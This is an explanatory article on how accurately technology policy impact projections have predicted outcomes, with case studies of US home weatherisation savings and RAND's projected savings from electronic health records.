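# How accurate projections of technology policy impact have proved

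## What an impact projection claims and how it is checked

An impact projection is a numerical estimate of what a policy will change. Ministers, companies and campaign groups attach these estimates to proposals for technology and industrial policy, usually as a number of jobs, a sum of money, a tonnage of emissions or the time by which a rival country will fall behind. Analysts make an ex ante projection before a policy takes effect and carry out an ex post evaluation afterwards to measure what it changed. Some governments have written rules for both. British departments must follow the UK government's *Green Book* (2026) when they appraise a large spending proposal, and they use its *Magenta Book* (2026) when they evaluate the proposal later.

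A minister who promises that "this law will create 40,000 jobs" is claiming that employment will be 40,000 higher if the law passes than if it fails. The future without the policy is the counterfactual. It cannot be observed if the law passes, so the analyst has to forecast it, and that forecast is the baseline. The Green Book calls this "business as usual", in which firms keep pursuing their own plans and public bodies keep spending their existing budgets. A baseline that is too pessimistic makes the policy look better than it is.

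The American stimulus law of 2009 is the standard illustration. Romer and Bernstein (2009), in *The Job Impact of the American Recovery and Investment Plan*, written for the incoming Obama administration, projected that unemployment in late 2010 would be 7.0 percent with the package and 8.8 percent without it. The economist Mark Zandi projected a little under 9 percent with the package and 11 percent without it. Both projections put the effect at about two percentage points, but they used different baselines. Unemployment then rose above the path that Romer and Bernstein had projected without the stimulus. Opponents could take this as proof that the law had failed, and supporters could answer that it had worked as promised from a worse starting point, because the observed unemployment rate is consistent with both explanations.

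The Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress on budgets, explained in *Estimated Impact of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act* (2014) that five years of new data had helped it little, because nobody can observe how the economy would have done without the law. It estimated that the law raised employment in the last quarter of 2010 by 0.6 million to 3.5 million people. The range is wide because the office had to multiply each kind of spending by an assumed effect per dollar, and for federal purchases that assumption ran from $0.50 to $2.50 of extra output. The evaluation was therefore largely a second projection, with better figures for the spending.

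### The parts of a projection

Most projections are the product of a few estimates. Suppose a government offers a grant to 20,000 small manufacturers that buy new machinery. The analyst estimates the uptake (how many firms will apply) and the effect per unit (how many jobs each firm will add beyond its baseline). A scaling factor then extends the result from the participating firms to the whole economy, for instance by adding jobs at their suppliers. The duration is how long the jobs last. The table compares an invented projection with an invented outcome in which every assumption was somewhat too optimistic.

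| Part | Projected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Uptake | 40% (8,000 firms) | 32% (6,400 firms) |
| Jobs added per firm, with the grant | 6 | 5.4 |
| Jobs the same firm would have added anyway (baseline) | 2 | 2.4 |
| Effect per firm | 4 | 3 |
| Scaling factor | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| Jobs | 40,000 | 19,200 |
| Duration | 5 years | 4 years |
| Job-years | 200,000 | 76,800 |

No assumption is wrong by more than 20 percent, yet the programme delivers less than half of the projected jobs and 38 percent of the projected job-years. This is partly because the projection multiplies its assumptions together. If five factors are each 20 percent lower than assumed, their product is about a third of the original figure. The effect per firm is also the difference between two larger numbers, so a 10 percent error in one and a 20 percent error in the other reduce it by 25 percent.

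If five factors all came in 20 percent higher than assumed, the impact would be about two and a half times the projection. When an analyst's errors are random, some cancel, so the projection will often be closer to the truth than the table suggests. Projections are less accurate when the errors in the assumptions all push the result in the same direction.

Estimates of how long an effect will last deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because they are the part of a projection that analysts are least able to check. The UK government tells its departments to count the effects of a regulation over ten years and those of infrastructure over sixty. If a projection gets a regulation's yearly benefit right but the benefit ends after four years, the regulation delivers less than half of the projected ten-year total.

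### Gross counts, net effects and targets

The 6,400 firms in the table added an average of 5.4 jobs each, so a count of the new posts would give 34,560, or 86 percent of the promised 40,000. This gross figure includes the 2.4 jobs per firm that would have appeared anyway. Subtracting those jobs leaves a net effect of 19,200.

Gross counts can also understate a policy's effect. Recipients of stimulus money had to report how many jobs it paid for, and in 2013 they reported an average of about 76,000. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the law raised full-time-equivalent employment that year by 100,000 to 500,000. Some of the reported jobs would have existed without the law, but the reports covered only about a fifth of the money and left out subcontractors further down the chain and jobs that arose when newly paid workers spent their wages.

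The central question for a subsidy is how much of the subsidised activity would not have happened without it. This part is called additionality, or the but-for share, and the rest is deadweight. Bartik (2018), in *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, reviewed 34 estimates from 30 studies of the tax breaks and grants that American states and cities offer to individual firms. He concluded that a typical incentive probably changes the decisions of between 2 and 25 percent of the firms that receive it, and that many of the studies overestimate this share. At those rates, a city that pays $10,000 for each job at a subsidised firm pays between $40,000 and $500,000 for each job it would not otherwise have had.

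A job that is additional for a city may still add nothing for the country, if the firm would otherwise have opened in the next state or the worker left another employer. Economists call this displacement. The UK government tells analysts to assume, as a rule, that each new job will be filled by someone leaving another one. Anyone who assumes otherwise needs compelling evidence and the signature of the department's chief economist. Analysts also may not count the knock-on effects of extra spending as a benefit, since almost any public spending produces them. Under these rules the scaling factor of 1.25 in the table would become zero. The grant might still be worth paying for, because workers can move into more productive jobs, but a headline about 40,000 jobs would misdescribe it.

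A projection predicts what a policy will do, while a target states what its sponsors want it to do. The two are easy to confuse because both are expressed as a number with a date. Romer and Bernstein explained that the president-elect had set a goal of saving or creating at least 3 million jobs by the end of 2010, so they analysed what kind of package would be large enough to reach it. A target may be missed because the forecast was wrong, but it may equally be missed because the budget never came or nobody enforced the deadline.

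### Measuring the effect afterwards

Every evaluation method estimates what would have happened without the policy. Suppose the machinery grant operates in only one region, and factory employment there rises from 100,000 to 106,000 over three years.

The simplest method is to compare employment before and after the grant and attribute all 6,000 jobs to it. That is right only if employment would otherwise have stayed flat. In The Incidental Economist's *Methods*, the health researchers Justin Dimick and Andrew Ryan warn that if patients' results were already improving before a new policy, a before-and-after study will make the policy look responsible for the improvement. With a long run of earlier data, evaluators can do better by extending the old trend and measuring the departure from it, but they then have to assume that nothing else changed at about the same time.

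Difference-in-differences uses a comparison group. If factory employment in a neighbouring region without the grant rose from 100,000 to 104,000, the evaluator takes 4,000 as the growth to expect anyway and credits the grant with the other 2,000 of the 6,000 jobs gained in the region that received it. The method works only if employment in the two regions would have followed parallel trends without the grant. The UK government advises evaluators to compare the trends from before the policy, which helps but doesn't guarantee that they would have stayed parallel. The policy must also not affect the comparison group. If 1,000 of the new jobs had moved from the neighbouring region, both regions would have reached 105,000 without the grant. The grant would then have moved 1,000 jobs between regions and added none to the country, but the evaluator would still report a gain of 2,000.

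In a randomised controlled trial, the evaluator chooses by lottery which applicants receive the grant. With enough firms, the winners and losers will be alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded, so a later difference between them is the effect of the grant. This is the strongest of the three designs for the people or firms in the trial. But a small trial of a weak policy can easily miss a real effect or show one that does not exist. The UK government also warns that the strict protocol a trial needs can make its result a poor guide to ordinary conditions. Displacement is a problem here too if the winners hire the losers' staff. Many policies also cannot be assigned by lottery. For example, a legislature cannot apply a privacy law to a random half of companies, or an export ban to a random half of a rival's chip orders.

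The realisation rate is the measured effect divided by the projected effect, so a rate of 0.4 means that the policy delivered 40 percent of what was projected. Evaluators of energy-efficiency programmes often use the term, and the definitions from NREL, the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, include a gross version, which divides the savings that an evaluator confirms by the savings that the programme claimed. The machinery grant shows why it matters whether a rate is gross or net. Its net rate is 0.48 (19,200 over 40,000) and its gross rate is 0.72 (34,560 over 48,000), but mistakenly dividing the gross outcome by the net projection gives 0.86. For a projection of cost, a rate below 1 is favourable because the policy cost less than projected. The rate is only as reliable as the evaluation that measured the effect.

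### Why projections miss

Some error is unavoidable because data are poor, the future is uncertain, and forecasters make honest mistakes. But such errors should leave about as many projections too low as too high. Flyvbjerg (2005), in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*, found that errors in forecasts for big transport projects tended to fall in one direction, and used this reasoning to look for other causes.

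One such cause is optimism bias, an unintended tendency to expect better results than occur. Planners picture the project going well and overlook the ways it could go badly. *Over-optimism in government projects* (2013), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, describes a long-standing and persistent pattern of underestimating time and cost and overestimating benefits. The UK government requires its analysts to correct for this bias by raising their estimates of cost and duration and lowering their estimates of benefit, preferably by the average error in the department's own past forecasts.

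Strategic misrepresentation is a deliberately favourable estimate, made to win approval. Flyvbjerg traces it to competition for scarce funds and calls it lying. It can be rational for the sponsor, who gets the money now and answers for the forecast years later, if ever. An evaluator who has only the projection and the outcome cannot tell strategic misrepresentation from optimism bias, because the difference lies in what the forecaster believed. The difference still affects the remedy. Comparison with past results may correct an optimist's estimate, but a forecaster who already knows the true figure will change the estimate only if there is a penalty for being wrong.

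The selection effect can occur without wishful thinking or dishonesty. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to deliver less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose ten proposals are each truly worth 100, and ten careful analysts estimate one each. Their errors are as likely to be high as low and have a standard deviation of 30, so about two thirds of the estimates fall between 70 and 130. The government funds the proposal with the highest estimate. That estimate will be above 100 unless all ten analysts underestimated, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. On average it is about 146. The proposal delivers 100, which is a realisation rate of 0.68 against that average.

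The size of the gap depends on how many proposals compete and how rough the estimates are. With two proposals the winning estimate averages 117, and with thirty it averages 161. With ten proposals, halving the standard deviation to 15 lowers the average to 123. Real differences between proposals also shrink the gap, because the best proposal then tends to have the highest estimate. For three options of equal value, Smith and Winkler put the expected disappointment at 0.85 standard deviations. It falls to 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they lie three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in the simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007) reported in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

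The winner's curse in auctions is closely related to the optimizer's curse. A reader commenting on *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, pointed out that the lowest bidder for a contract has very likely underestimated the cost of the work and can expect to lose money on it.

Selection also favors the other two faults, enthusiasm and deliberate inflation. If one of the ten sponsors adds 30 to an honest estimate for either reason, that proposal wins about one time in three instead of one in ten.

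## Home insulation in the United States: engineering savings against a randomised trial

Projections for home insulation are unusually easy to compare with outcomes, because both are amounts of energy and utility companies already meter energy use. Since 1976, the US government has paid to insulate the homes of more than 7 million poor households through the Weatherization Assistance Program. Before any work starts, a computer model forecasts how much energy each house will save. In a randomised experiment in Michigan, three economists found that the houses saved about a third of the forecast.

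### How an audit forecasts savings

The physics is simple. Heat escapes through a ceiling faster if the ceiling is large or the weather is cold, and more slowly if its R-value, the standard measure of resistance to heat flow, is high. Engineers measure a year's cold in degree days: a day that averages 25°F, against a threshold of 65°F, adds 40. The fuel that a furnace burns to replace the lost heat is then roughly

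fuel per year = 24 × area × degree days ÷ (R-value × furnace efficiency)

Suppose a house has a 1,000-square-foot attic and a furnace that is 80 percent efficient, in a place with 6,500 heating degree days a year. Raising the attic insulation from R-11 to R-38 saves 12.6 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas a year. At $10 per million Btu and a 3 percent discount rate, those savings are worth about $1,900 over twenty years. But if the auditor misjudged the old insulation and it was really R-19, the same job saves 5.1 million Btu a year, worth about $760 over twenty years. If the job cost $1,500, it would then fail a cost-benefit test that it passed on the auditor's estimate.

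Real audits follow the same logic with many more inputs. In Michigan, staff from local agencies recorded each home's structure, insulation, heating system and appliances, and entered them with the local climate and prices into the National Energy Audit Tool. The programme pays for an energy measure only if the tool projects at least a dollar of savings for each dollar of labour and materials. Illinois uses different software, which picks the measure with the highest ratio of savings to cost, recalculates the house with that measure installed, and then picks the next. The recalculation avoids counting the same saved heat twice, but it does not prevent the selection effect that Smith and Winkler described, because a measure is more likely to be chosen if the model overestimates its savings.

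### The Michigan experiment

Households that get through the programme's paperwork and waiting lists differ from those that do not, so comparing the two groups could mislead. Researchers also could not use a lottery to refuse a federal benefit to eligible families. Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018), in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, therefore randomised encouragement to apply. They randomly assigned about a quarter of 34,161 apparently eligible Michigan households to a recruitment campaign. From March 2011 a canvassing firm made almost 7,000 home visits and more than 32,000 phone calls, most of them automated, and held 2,720 follow-up appointments to help people with the forms. The researchers matched 28,888 of the households to their gas and electricity records.

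Although the work was free and worth about $5,000, only about 6 percent of the encouraged households had their homes weatherised, compared with less than 1 percent of the control group. The campaign cost more than $1,000 for each additional home weatherised.

Comparing all encouraged households with all control households preserves the randomisation, but 94 percent of the encouraged group received no insulation, which dilutes the effect. The researchers correct for this by dividing the difference in energy use by the difference in take-up. If the encouraged group uses 1 percent less energy, and the campaign caused 5 in every 100 of its members to get the work done, those five must have cut their use by 20 percent on average. This holds only if the campaign did not change energy use in any other way. As a partial check, the researchers looked at encouraged households that never had the work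 done and found no change in their consumption.

The estimated cut in energy use was 20 percent. The division also magnifies noise, and the standard error is 8 percentage points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 36 percent. Even a 36 percent cut would be less than 60 percent of the projected saving. The table compares the audit projections with the experimental estimates, assuming that the improvements last sixteen years.

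| | Audit projection | Experimental estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Energy saved per year | 56 million Btu | 17 million Btu |
| Energy bills saved per year | $653 | $232 |
| Annual return, household's view | 11.9% | −2.3% |
| Annual return, society's view | 3.1% | −7.8% |
| Cost per ton of CO2 avoided | $38 | $201 |

Realised savings were therefore 31 percent of projected savings in energy and 36 percent in money. The share is higher in money because electricity costs more per Btu than gas and electricity savings came closer to the projection. Fowlie and colleagues also compare a lifetime saving of $2,349 with a projected $9,810, but that comparison exaggerates the gap because the first figure uses a discount rate of 6 percent, while the second uses 3 percent and a higher gas price.

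The work cost an average of $4,585 per home, about twice the $2,349 in discounted savings. The rate of return in the table is the discount rate at which the savings would exactly repay that cost. It is negative because sixteen years of savings come to about $3,700 before discounting. The return to society is worse, even though it includes the value of avoided pollution, because the researchers valued the saved energy at wholesale prices. Retail bills also cover pipes and power lines, whose cost does not fall when one house uses less, so other customers have to pay that share.

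These figures differ from those in press coverage of the working paper. Fahey (2015), in *Home efficiency upgrades fall short, don't pay, study says*, reported for the Associated Press that projected savings were 2.5 times actual savings. The published article puts them at more than three times actual savings. Its estimate of lifetime savings is close to the $2,400 reported in 2015, but its estimated cost per ton of carbon dioxide is $201, down from $329.

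The published 2018 article also relies more on the experiment, taking its main estimate from the random assignment. Nadel (2016), in *Critiques of Energy Efficiency Policies and Programs*, had objected that the working paper had usable data on only 436 weatherised homes from the experiment, too few for a reliable result, and drew its savings estimate from a larger comparison without random assignment. In the 2018 version, the non-random comparison, among people who had applied to the programme, shows savings of only 8 to 10 percent. The researchers suspect that errors in the agencies' records of who received the work lowered that figure.

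### Other programmes and the causes of the gap

Other programmes have also saved less than projected. Christensen, Francisco and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing the Wedge Between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs*, found that homes in the Illinois branch of the weatherisation programme achieved 51 percent of projected savings. For comparison, they cite 58 percent for a utility's programme in Wisconsin, 73 percent for insulation and air sealing in Massachusetts, and 38 percent for Michigan. The Michigan figure is closer to the working paper's ratio than to the published one. In California's public schools the rate was 24 percent, according to *Realization Rate*, a summary from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC).

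These percentages are not comparable enough to rank the programmes, because they come from different fuels, types of work and methods of evaluation. Even for the Wisconsin study alone, Fowlie and colleagues report gas savings of 29 percent of the engineering forecast, half the figure that the Illinois researchers quote for it. But all the percentages are well below 100.

The Illinois researchers also tried to explain the gap. They used billing data for more than 9,800 homes that the programme treated between 2009 and 2016 to train a machine-learning model to predict how much energy each home would have used without the work. This let them estimate each home's shortfall in savings and compare the shortfalls across types of work and contractors.

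The researchers tested three causes of the gap between projected and measured savings. The first was error in the engineering model, which could account for up to 41 percent of the gap. Much of this error came from walls. The shortfall was about 20 percentage points larger in homes where the programme spent more than $1,500 on wall insulation. The second cause was poor workmanship. The researchers judged each contractor by its results in earlier years, so that a run of difficult houses in the current year would not count against it. If every contractor had matched the best 5 percent, the gap would have shrunk by up to 43 percent. The third cause was the rebound effect, in which people heat their homes more once heating costs less. It explained at most 6 percent of the gap.

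If a house was projected to save 100 units of energy but saved 51, these shares attribute about 20 of the missing units to the model, 21 to workmanship and 3 to rebound. These are upper limits, and the categories may overlap. The division between the model and workmanship also depends on the purpose of the forecast, because a model that assumes flawless installation may describe the physics correctly but still poorly predict what ordinary crews will achieve.

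The Michigan study also found little sign of rebound. Surveyors visited homes on cold days and found weatherised ones about 0.65°F warmer, a difference that could be chance, with thermostats set about 0.6°F lower. The two studies differ on workmanship. Fowlie and colleagues found no link between a contractor's experience in the programme and the share of projected savings that its jobs delivered, and concluded that the audit tool was the most likely cause of the shortfall. But they called their measure of experience imperfect, and years in the programme are a weaker guide to a crew's skill than its past results, so the Illinois estimate deserves more weight on this question.

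### The efficiency experts' objections

The critics' strongest objection was to the working paper's publicity, which presented one programme in one state as a verdict on home efficiency in general. In a reply, *Residential energy efficiency works* (2015), Martin Kushler of the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy, a research and advocacy group, pointed out that low-income programmes cost about 14 cents per kilowatt-hour saved, against 3.3 cents for residential programmes as a whole. Fowlie herself told the *Washington Post* that she would not generalise from the Michigan result. Energy work can also fall short of its projected savings and still recover its cost. In Illinois, savings were only half those projected, but the energy benefits still exceeded the cost of the energy work in about 42 percent of homes.

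Other objections concern the forecast. The Natural Resources Defense Council's post *Two weeks on, a "WAP-up" on that E2e weatherization study* accepted the savings estimate but objected that the audit tool is meant to prioritise work within a house and that nobody uses it to measure savings. But the tool approves only work forecast to save at least a dollar for every dollar spent, so it has to get the amounts right as well as the order. And a 2012 survey that Kushler himself co-wrote found that regulators in 81 percent of the states with significant efficiency programmes did use advance engineering estimates to measure savings.

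Kushler and Nadel also argued that the fault is easy to fix by calibrating the model to each home's energy bills, which the Michigan auditors had not done. They cite evidence from New York that calibration, along with other steps, raised the accuracy of savings estimates from 60 to 90 percent. They are right that the bills would have exposed a problem. The model overstated the homes' gas use before the work by more than 25 percent, and its projected saving of 56 million Btu was about 62 percent of the energy the homes would have used without the work.

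Calibration would not have been enough in Michigan. The audits projected cuts of 46 percent in gas use and 15 percent in electricity use. Applying those percentages to what the homes would really have used gives a saving of about 39 million Btu, still more than twice the measured 17 million.

Nadel also objected that the homes in the study used less energy than the programme's usual homes and so had less to save. That may explain why the savings were small in absolute terms, but it doesn't explain why they fell short of the forecast, because auditors made the forecast house by house.

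Other objections concern whether the programme is worth its cost. Critics said the researchers had counted health and safety repairs as part of the cost of saving energy. The average cost does include these repairs, which made up about a fifth of spending per home. Without them it is about $3,700, still more than the savings under every combination of lifespan and discount rate the researchers tried. Kushler added that the 2009 stimulus had raised costs by bringing in a large amount of money and many new staff. However, the Michigan programme paid less than homeowners in the Wisconsin utility programme did for three of four common measures, and about the same for the fourth.

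The benefits other than energy savings are harder to value. ACEEE cited an earlier Energy Department review that put improvements in health, safety and comfort at $3,466 per home. Adding that to the $2,349 of energy savings would take the total above the cost, so whether the programme is worthwhile depends on this figure. A later government evaluation by Oak Ridge National Laboratory claimed benefits of more than $13,000 per home. It estimated that each retrofit prevents deaths valued at nearly $5,000. Fowlie and colleagues traced this estimate to a survey question about whether anyone had needed medical attention because the home was too cold or too hot, followed by a chain of assumptions. Nadel accepted that the laboratory may have overestimated the total but still thought the extra benefits substantial. These benefits do not affect the realisation rate for energy.

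### Correcting the forecast in Oregon

Evaluators inside the weatherisation programme had been reporting since the 1990s that savings fell short of projections, and some had improved their models in response. Energy Trust of Oregon, a non-profit that gives utility customers incentives to insulate their homes, routinely makes such corrections. It credits each project with a fixed saving per square foot of insulation, later checks that figure against meter readings, and adjusts the savings it claims for future projects.

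*Recurve Analysis of Residential Insulation Impacts, 2013-2018* (Rubado, 2022), a memo to Energy Trust's board, reports an analysis that compared each home's energy use in the year before the insulation work with the year after, adjusted for weather, and subtracted the change in a matched group of homes that had not taken part. In 731 homes with electric heating, insulation saved 63 percent of what Energy Trust had claimed. In 1,848 homes with gas heating, it saved 195 percent of the claimed amount, or 100 therms (10 million Btu) a year instead of 51.

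Both gaps are larger than the statistical uncertainty. The evidence is weaker than Michigan's in one respect, because the owners chose to insulate and a matched group may differ from them in ways the meters did not record. Rubado also had to drop every home whose owners made other efficiency improvements at the same time, so the remaining homes may not represent the whole programme.

The two errors need different treatment, because a single correction for "insulation" would have made one of the forecasts worse. Rubado suggested that some owners of electrically heated homes also burn wood or gas, so part of the saving does not show up on the electricity meter. Tighter screening would raise the measured savings but exclude many rural households that depend on wood stoves.

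Feedback from measured results is also slow. In the milder part of the state, Energy Trust claimed the same saving of 0.060 therms per square foot for a typical gas-heated ceiling from 2013 to 2018, and the memo reached the board in March 2022. If Energy Trust adopts the measured values, its claim for insulating a 1,000-square-foot ceiling will fall from about 1,360 to 870 kilowatt-hours a year in an electrically heated house and rise from 59 to 114 therms a year in a gas-heated one.

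## Electronic health records: the 81 billion dollar saving

In 2005 researchers at RAND, a non-profit American research organisation, projected that electronic health records could eventually save the United States more than $81 billion a year. In 2009 Congress voted to pay hospitals and doctors to adopt them. Adoption rose quickly, but there is little evidence of the projected savings. They are also harder to measure than the savings from insulation, because there are no meter readings to help estimate what a hospital would have spent if it had kept its paper files.

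An electronic health record is a patient's chart in digital form. More complete systems also let doctors order drugs and tests on screen, warn them about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, and send the chart to other hospitals and practices. Systems that can exchange data this way are called interoperable.

### How RAND reached the figure

Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues (2005) estimated in *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care* that 20 to 25 percent of hospitals and 15 to 20 percent of doctors' offices had adopted electronic medical record systems, including those that had signed a contract but not yet installed anything. Complex technologies had taken about fifteen years to spread through other industries, so the researchers assumed that adoption would rise from its 2004 level to 90 percent by the end of 2018.

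They then estimated the saving per provider from mostly peer-reviewed studies of hospitals and practices that had installed such systems, and asked experts to check some of the results. They left out findings that a system had saved nothing or made things worse, which they attributed to poor or unfinished implementation. One such study, published in 2005, found that ordering drugs by computer increased medication errors. They assumed that a carefully redesigned system would not have this problem.

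To estimate national savings, the team allowed for differences between the providers in the studies and those that had not yet adopted electronic records. Because the reported savings varied widely, they used Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation many times with values drawn at random from the range, and published the average.

At 90 percent adoption, that average was $77.4 billion a year. Hospitals accounted for $57.1 billion of it, including $34.7 billion from shorter stays and $13.7 billion from saving nurses' time. The other $20.4 billion came from care outside hospitals, more than half of it from cheaper or less frequent prescribing.

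The remaining $4 billion or so of the headline figure came from preventing harmful drug reactions. About 8 million of these occur outside hospitals each year. The researchers assumed that a third to a half were preventable, and that ordering drugs on screen would avoid about two thirds of those, or 2 million. At $1,000 to $2,000 each, avoiding them would save about $3.5 billion a year. Hospitals would save another $1 billion.

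The $81 billion is a gross figure for the final year. Efficiency savings would average $42 billion a year over the fifteen years, and buying and running the systems would cost about $115 billion in total. The researchers also estimated that better prevention and care of chronic illness could save about another $40 billion a year. They assumed the country would realise a fifth of the possible long-term benefit, although patients follow their doctors' advice on lifestyle only about a tenth of the time.

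Hillestad and colleagues called all these savings "potential" because they assumed that providers would adopt connected systems widely and use them effectively. They wrote that their estimates were "not predictions of what will happen but of what could happen". They also thought the figures fairly cautious. They calculated that national spending would have been an average of $346 billion a year lower if health care had matched the productivity gains that retailers got from computers.

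### From potential saving to campaign promise

Cerner, General Electric, Hewlett-Packard, Johnson & Johnson and Xerox sponsored the research. Cerner and General Electric sold electronic records systems. According to *In Second Look, Few Savings From Digital Health Records* (2013), a *New York Times* report, Cerner's annual revenue rose from $1 billion in 2005 to a projected $3 billion in 2013. The sponsors had an obvious interest in a large estimate, but the RAND team published its data and software so that others could change the assumptions. Publishing them is some evidence against strategic misrepresentation, though it doesn't rule out optimism bias.

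The estimate soon got more attention than its conditions. RAND's policy brief, *Health Information Technology* (2005), puts the savings under "potential", but a later heading is "The Government Should Act Now". The Commonwealth Fund (2005), a health foundation, reported that widespread and effective use of connected records "would slice" $162 billion a year from the nation's health bill.

In 2008 Barack Obama's presidential campaign counted the $77 billion as more than half of a projected $120 billion in annual savings, or $2,500 for a typical family, and promised to deliver it by the end of a first term. Henig and Robertson (2008), in *Obama's Inflated Health 'Savings'*, a review for FactCheck.org, pointed out that RAND's model did not reach $77 billion until 2019. RAND projected a saving of only $21 billion in the fifth year of its adoption period. The campaign also took credit for savings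 at hospitals that had already adopted electronic records or would do so anyway. Hillestad told the reviewers that he was not very confident that adoption would reach 90 percent even by 2019.

### The budget office's objections

*Evidence on the Costs and Benefits of Health Information Technology* (Hagen and Richmond, 2008), published by the Congressional Budget Office in May, concluded that RAND's estimate was a poor guide to what any law would achieve. RAND had estimated the technology's potential effect, but Congress needed an estimate of a bill's likely effect, which has to allow for obstacles.

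The main obstacle was that insurers paid most doctors a fee for each service. If a record shows that a patient has already had a scan, the insurer saves the price of a second one, but the practice that would have done it loses income. In its estimate, RAND assumed that "appropriate changes in health care" would remove such obstacles.

Hagen and Richmond also thought that leaving out the unfavourable studies had biased the result, perhaps substantially. RAND answered in *Some Concerns About the CBO Study* that it had omitted only a few cases of negative effects, mostly errors, and had assumed that systems with such faults would not spread. It added that its total was conservative because it had left out many possible benefits.

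The largest item in the total, shorter hospital stays, rested on weak evidence from three studies. Two covered one hospital each and reported reductions of 5 and 30 percent, and the third used data from 1996, when hospitals were already cutting costs under pressure from insurers. RAND assumed that a hospital's costs would fall in proportion to the length of stay. But if records shorten a stay by speeding up tests and procedures, some of the cost moves to an earlier day. Hospitals can also shorten stays by sending patients to nursing facilities, where spending rises. The estimate of savings on paperwork was weak too. About half of doctors worked in small practices, where the person who fetches the charts usually also books appointments and sends out bills, so these practices could seldom cut a whole job.

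The two organisations also disagreed about the counterfactual. RAND measured savings against the level of adoption in 2004, so it counted every later adopter as a gain. In *The RAND health IT study redux* (2008), the budget office's director replied that records would keep spreading under existing law, and that only the adoption a new law added should be credited to it. RAND objected that its study was not fixed to 2004, since adoption in its model rose for fifteen years. Adoption did rise in the model, but RAND still measured the savings against the 2004 level, so it estimated the value of the technology rather than the effect of a policy.

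The difference became clear when the budget office had to forecast the effect of a real bill. The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act, known as HITECH, became part of the 2009 stimulus law. It offered bonuses to doctors and hospitals that adopted qualifying records and set later penalties for those that did not. A summary by the House Committees on Energy and Commerce, Ways and Means, and Science and Technology (2009) put the bonuses at $40,000 to $65,000 per physician. The table compares RAND's projection with the Congressional Budget Office (2009) forecast for a draft of the bill.

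| | RAND, 2005 | Congressional Budget Office, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| What it estimates | What records could save | What the bill would change |
| Baseline | Adoption stays at its 2004 level | Adoption grows under existing law |
| Hospitals with records | 90%, up from 20–25% | 70% in 2019, against 45% without the bill |
| Doctors with records | 90%, up from 15–20% | 90% in 2019, against 65% without the bill |
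| Saving | About $80 billion a year in the final year | 0.3% of health spending over 2011–2019 |

Hillestad (2008), in *The Potential Benefits and Costs of Increased Adoption of Health Information Technology*, told a Senate committee that $80 billion was 4 percent of the country's $2 trillion in health spending. On the same base, 0.3 percent is $6 billion. Part of this gap comes from the baseline. RAND attributed $77 billion in savings to a rise in adoption of roughly 70 percentage points, while the bill would add about 25. If savings are proportional to adoption, RAND's figures imply that the bill would save about $28 billion a year. Most of the rest comes from the budget office's lower estimate of savings per new adopter and RAND's use of the final year instead of an average over the period.

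The budget office did not expect the programme to pay for itself. It forecast $32.7 billion in payments through Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, and $12.5 billion in savings to them by 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act*. The office also expected the effect on spending to shrink later, because nearly every provider would have adopted records within 25 years even without the programme.

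### What the subsidies bought

RAND had argued that subsidies would speed up adoption, and they did. *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals* (Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2014) found that adoption among independent hospitals, those that do not belong to a chain, rose from 48 percent in 2008 to 77 percent in 2011. It estimated that without the law the rate would have been 67 percent in 2011 and would have reached 77 percent by 2013, so the subsidies brought adoption forward by about two years.

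Because the government also paid hospitals that would have adopted the technology anyway, each additional adoption cost $48 million. Only about one in eight of the independent hospitals that had the technology in 2011 adopted it because of the incentives. That share is within the range of 2 to 25 percent that Bartik found for state and city incentives to firms.

A later study found a larger effect. Julia Adler-Milstein of the University of Michigan used difference-in-differences to compare 4,268 hospitals eligible for the payments with 851 that were not, from 2008 to 2015, according to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*. Among eligible hospitals, adoption rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments and 14.2 points a year afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals, the yearly rise went from 0.1 to 3.3 points, according to the University of Michigan's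 *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017). Her estimate of the law's effect is the difference between the two groups' increases, about 8 points a year. The government had by then paid acute care hospitals about $21 billion.

The estimate holds only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the law. That is doubtful, because the payments went to acute care hospitals and the comparison group consisted of other kinds, which may have had less use for such systems. The studies also count different things. Dranove and colleagues counted a hospital as an adopter if it had at least one of two advanced functions, as The Incidental Economist's *What did the HITECH Act do?* explains. Adoption was much lower under stricter definitions. The Congressional Budget Office put it at 11 percent of hospitals in 2006, although RAND had counted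 20 to 25 percent two years earlier. Both studies still support the claim that the payments sped up adoption, but they don't settle how much adoption the government got for its money, and neither measures savings.

### RAND's reassessment in 2013

Seven years after the projection was published, two other RAND researchers, Kellermann and Jones (2013), found in *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises* that the quality and efficiency of care were only marginally better, if at all. They gave three main reasons. Adoption had been slow, with only 40 percent of doctors and 27 percent of hospitals using even a "basic" system. The systems did not connect with one another, because health care organisations had had little incentive to buy or develop ones that could. Hospitals and practices had also mostly kept their old ways of working, often with software that was designed mainly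 for documentation and billing and that doctors found hard to use.

RAND's press release, *More Changes in Health Care Needed to Fulfill Promise* (2013), compared the promised $81 billion saving with the growth in annual health spending, which had risen by $800 billion since 2005. This comparison proves very little. RAND's model projected a saving of $59 billion in its tenth year, 2013. Even if that full saving had occurred, the country's $2.8 trillion in health spending would have been only about $2.86 trillion without it. A difference of 2 percent cannot be detected in a total that grew by 40 percent for reasons that include an ageing population and new treatments. The projection itself started from a forecast of steep growth in spending. RAND officials told the *New York Times* that the new analysis was not an attempt to estimate the records' effect in dollars.

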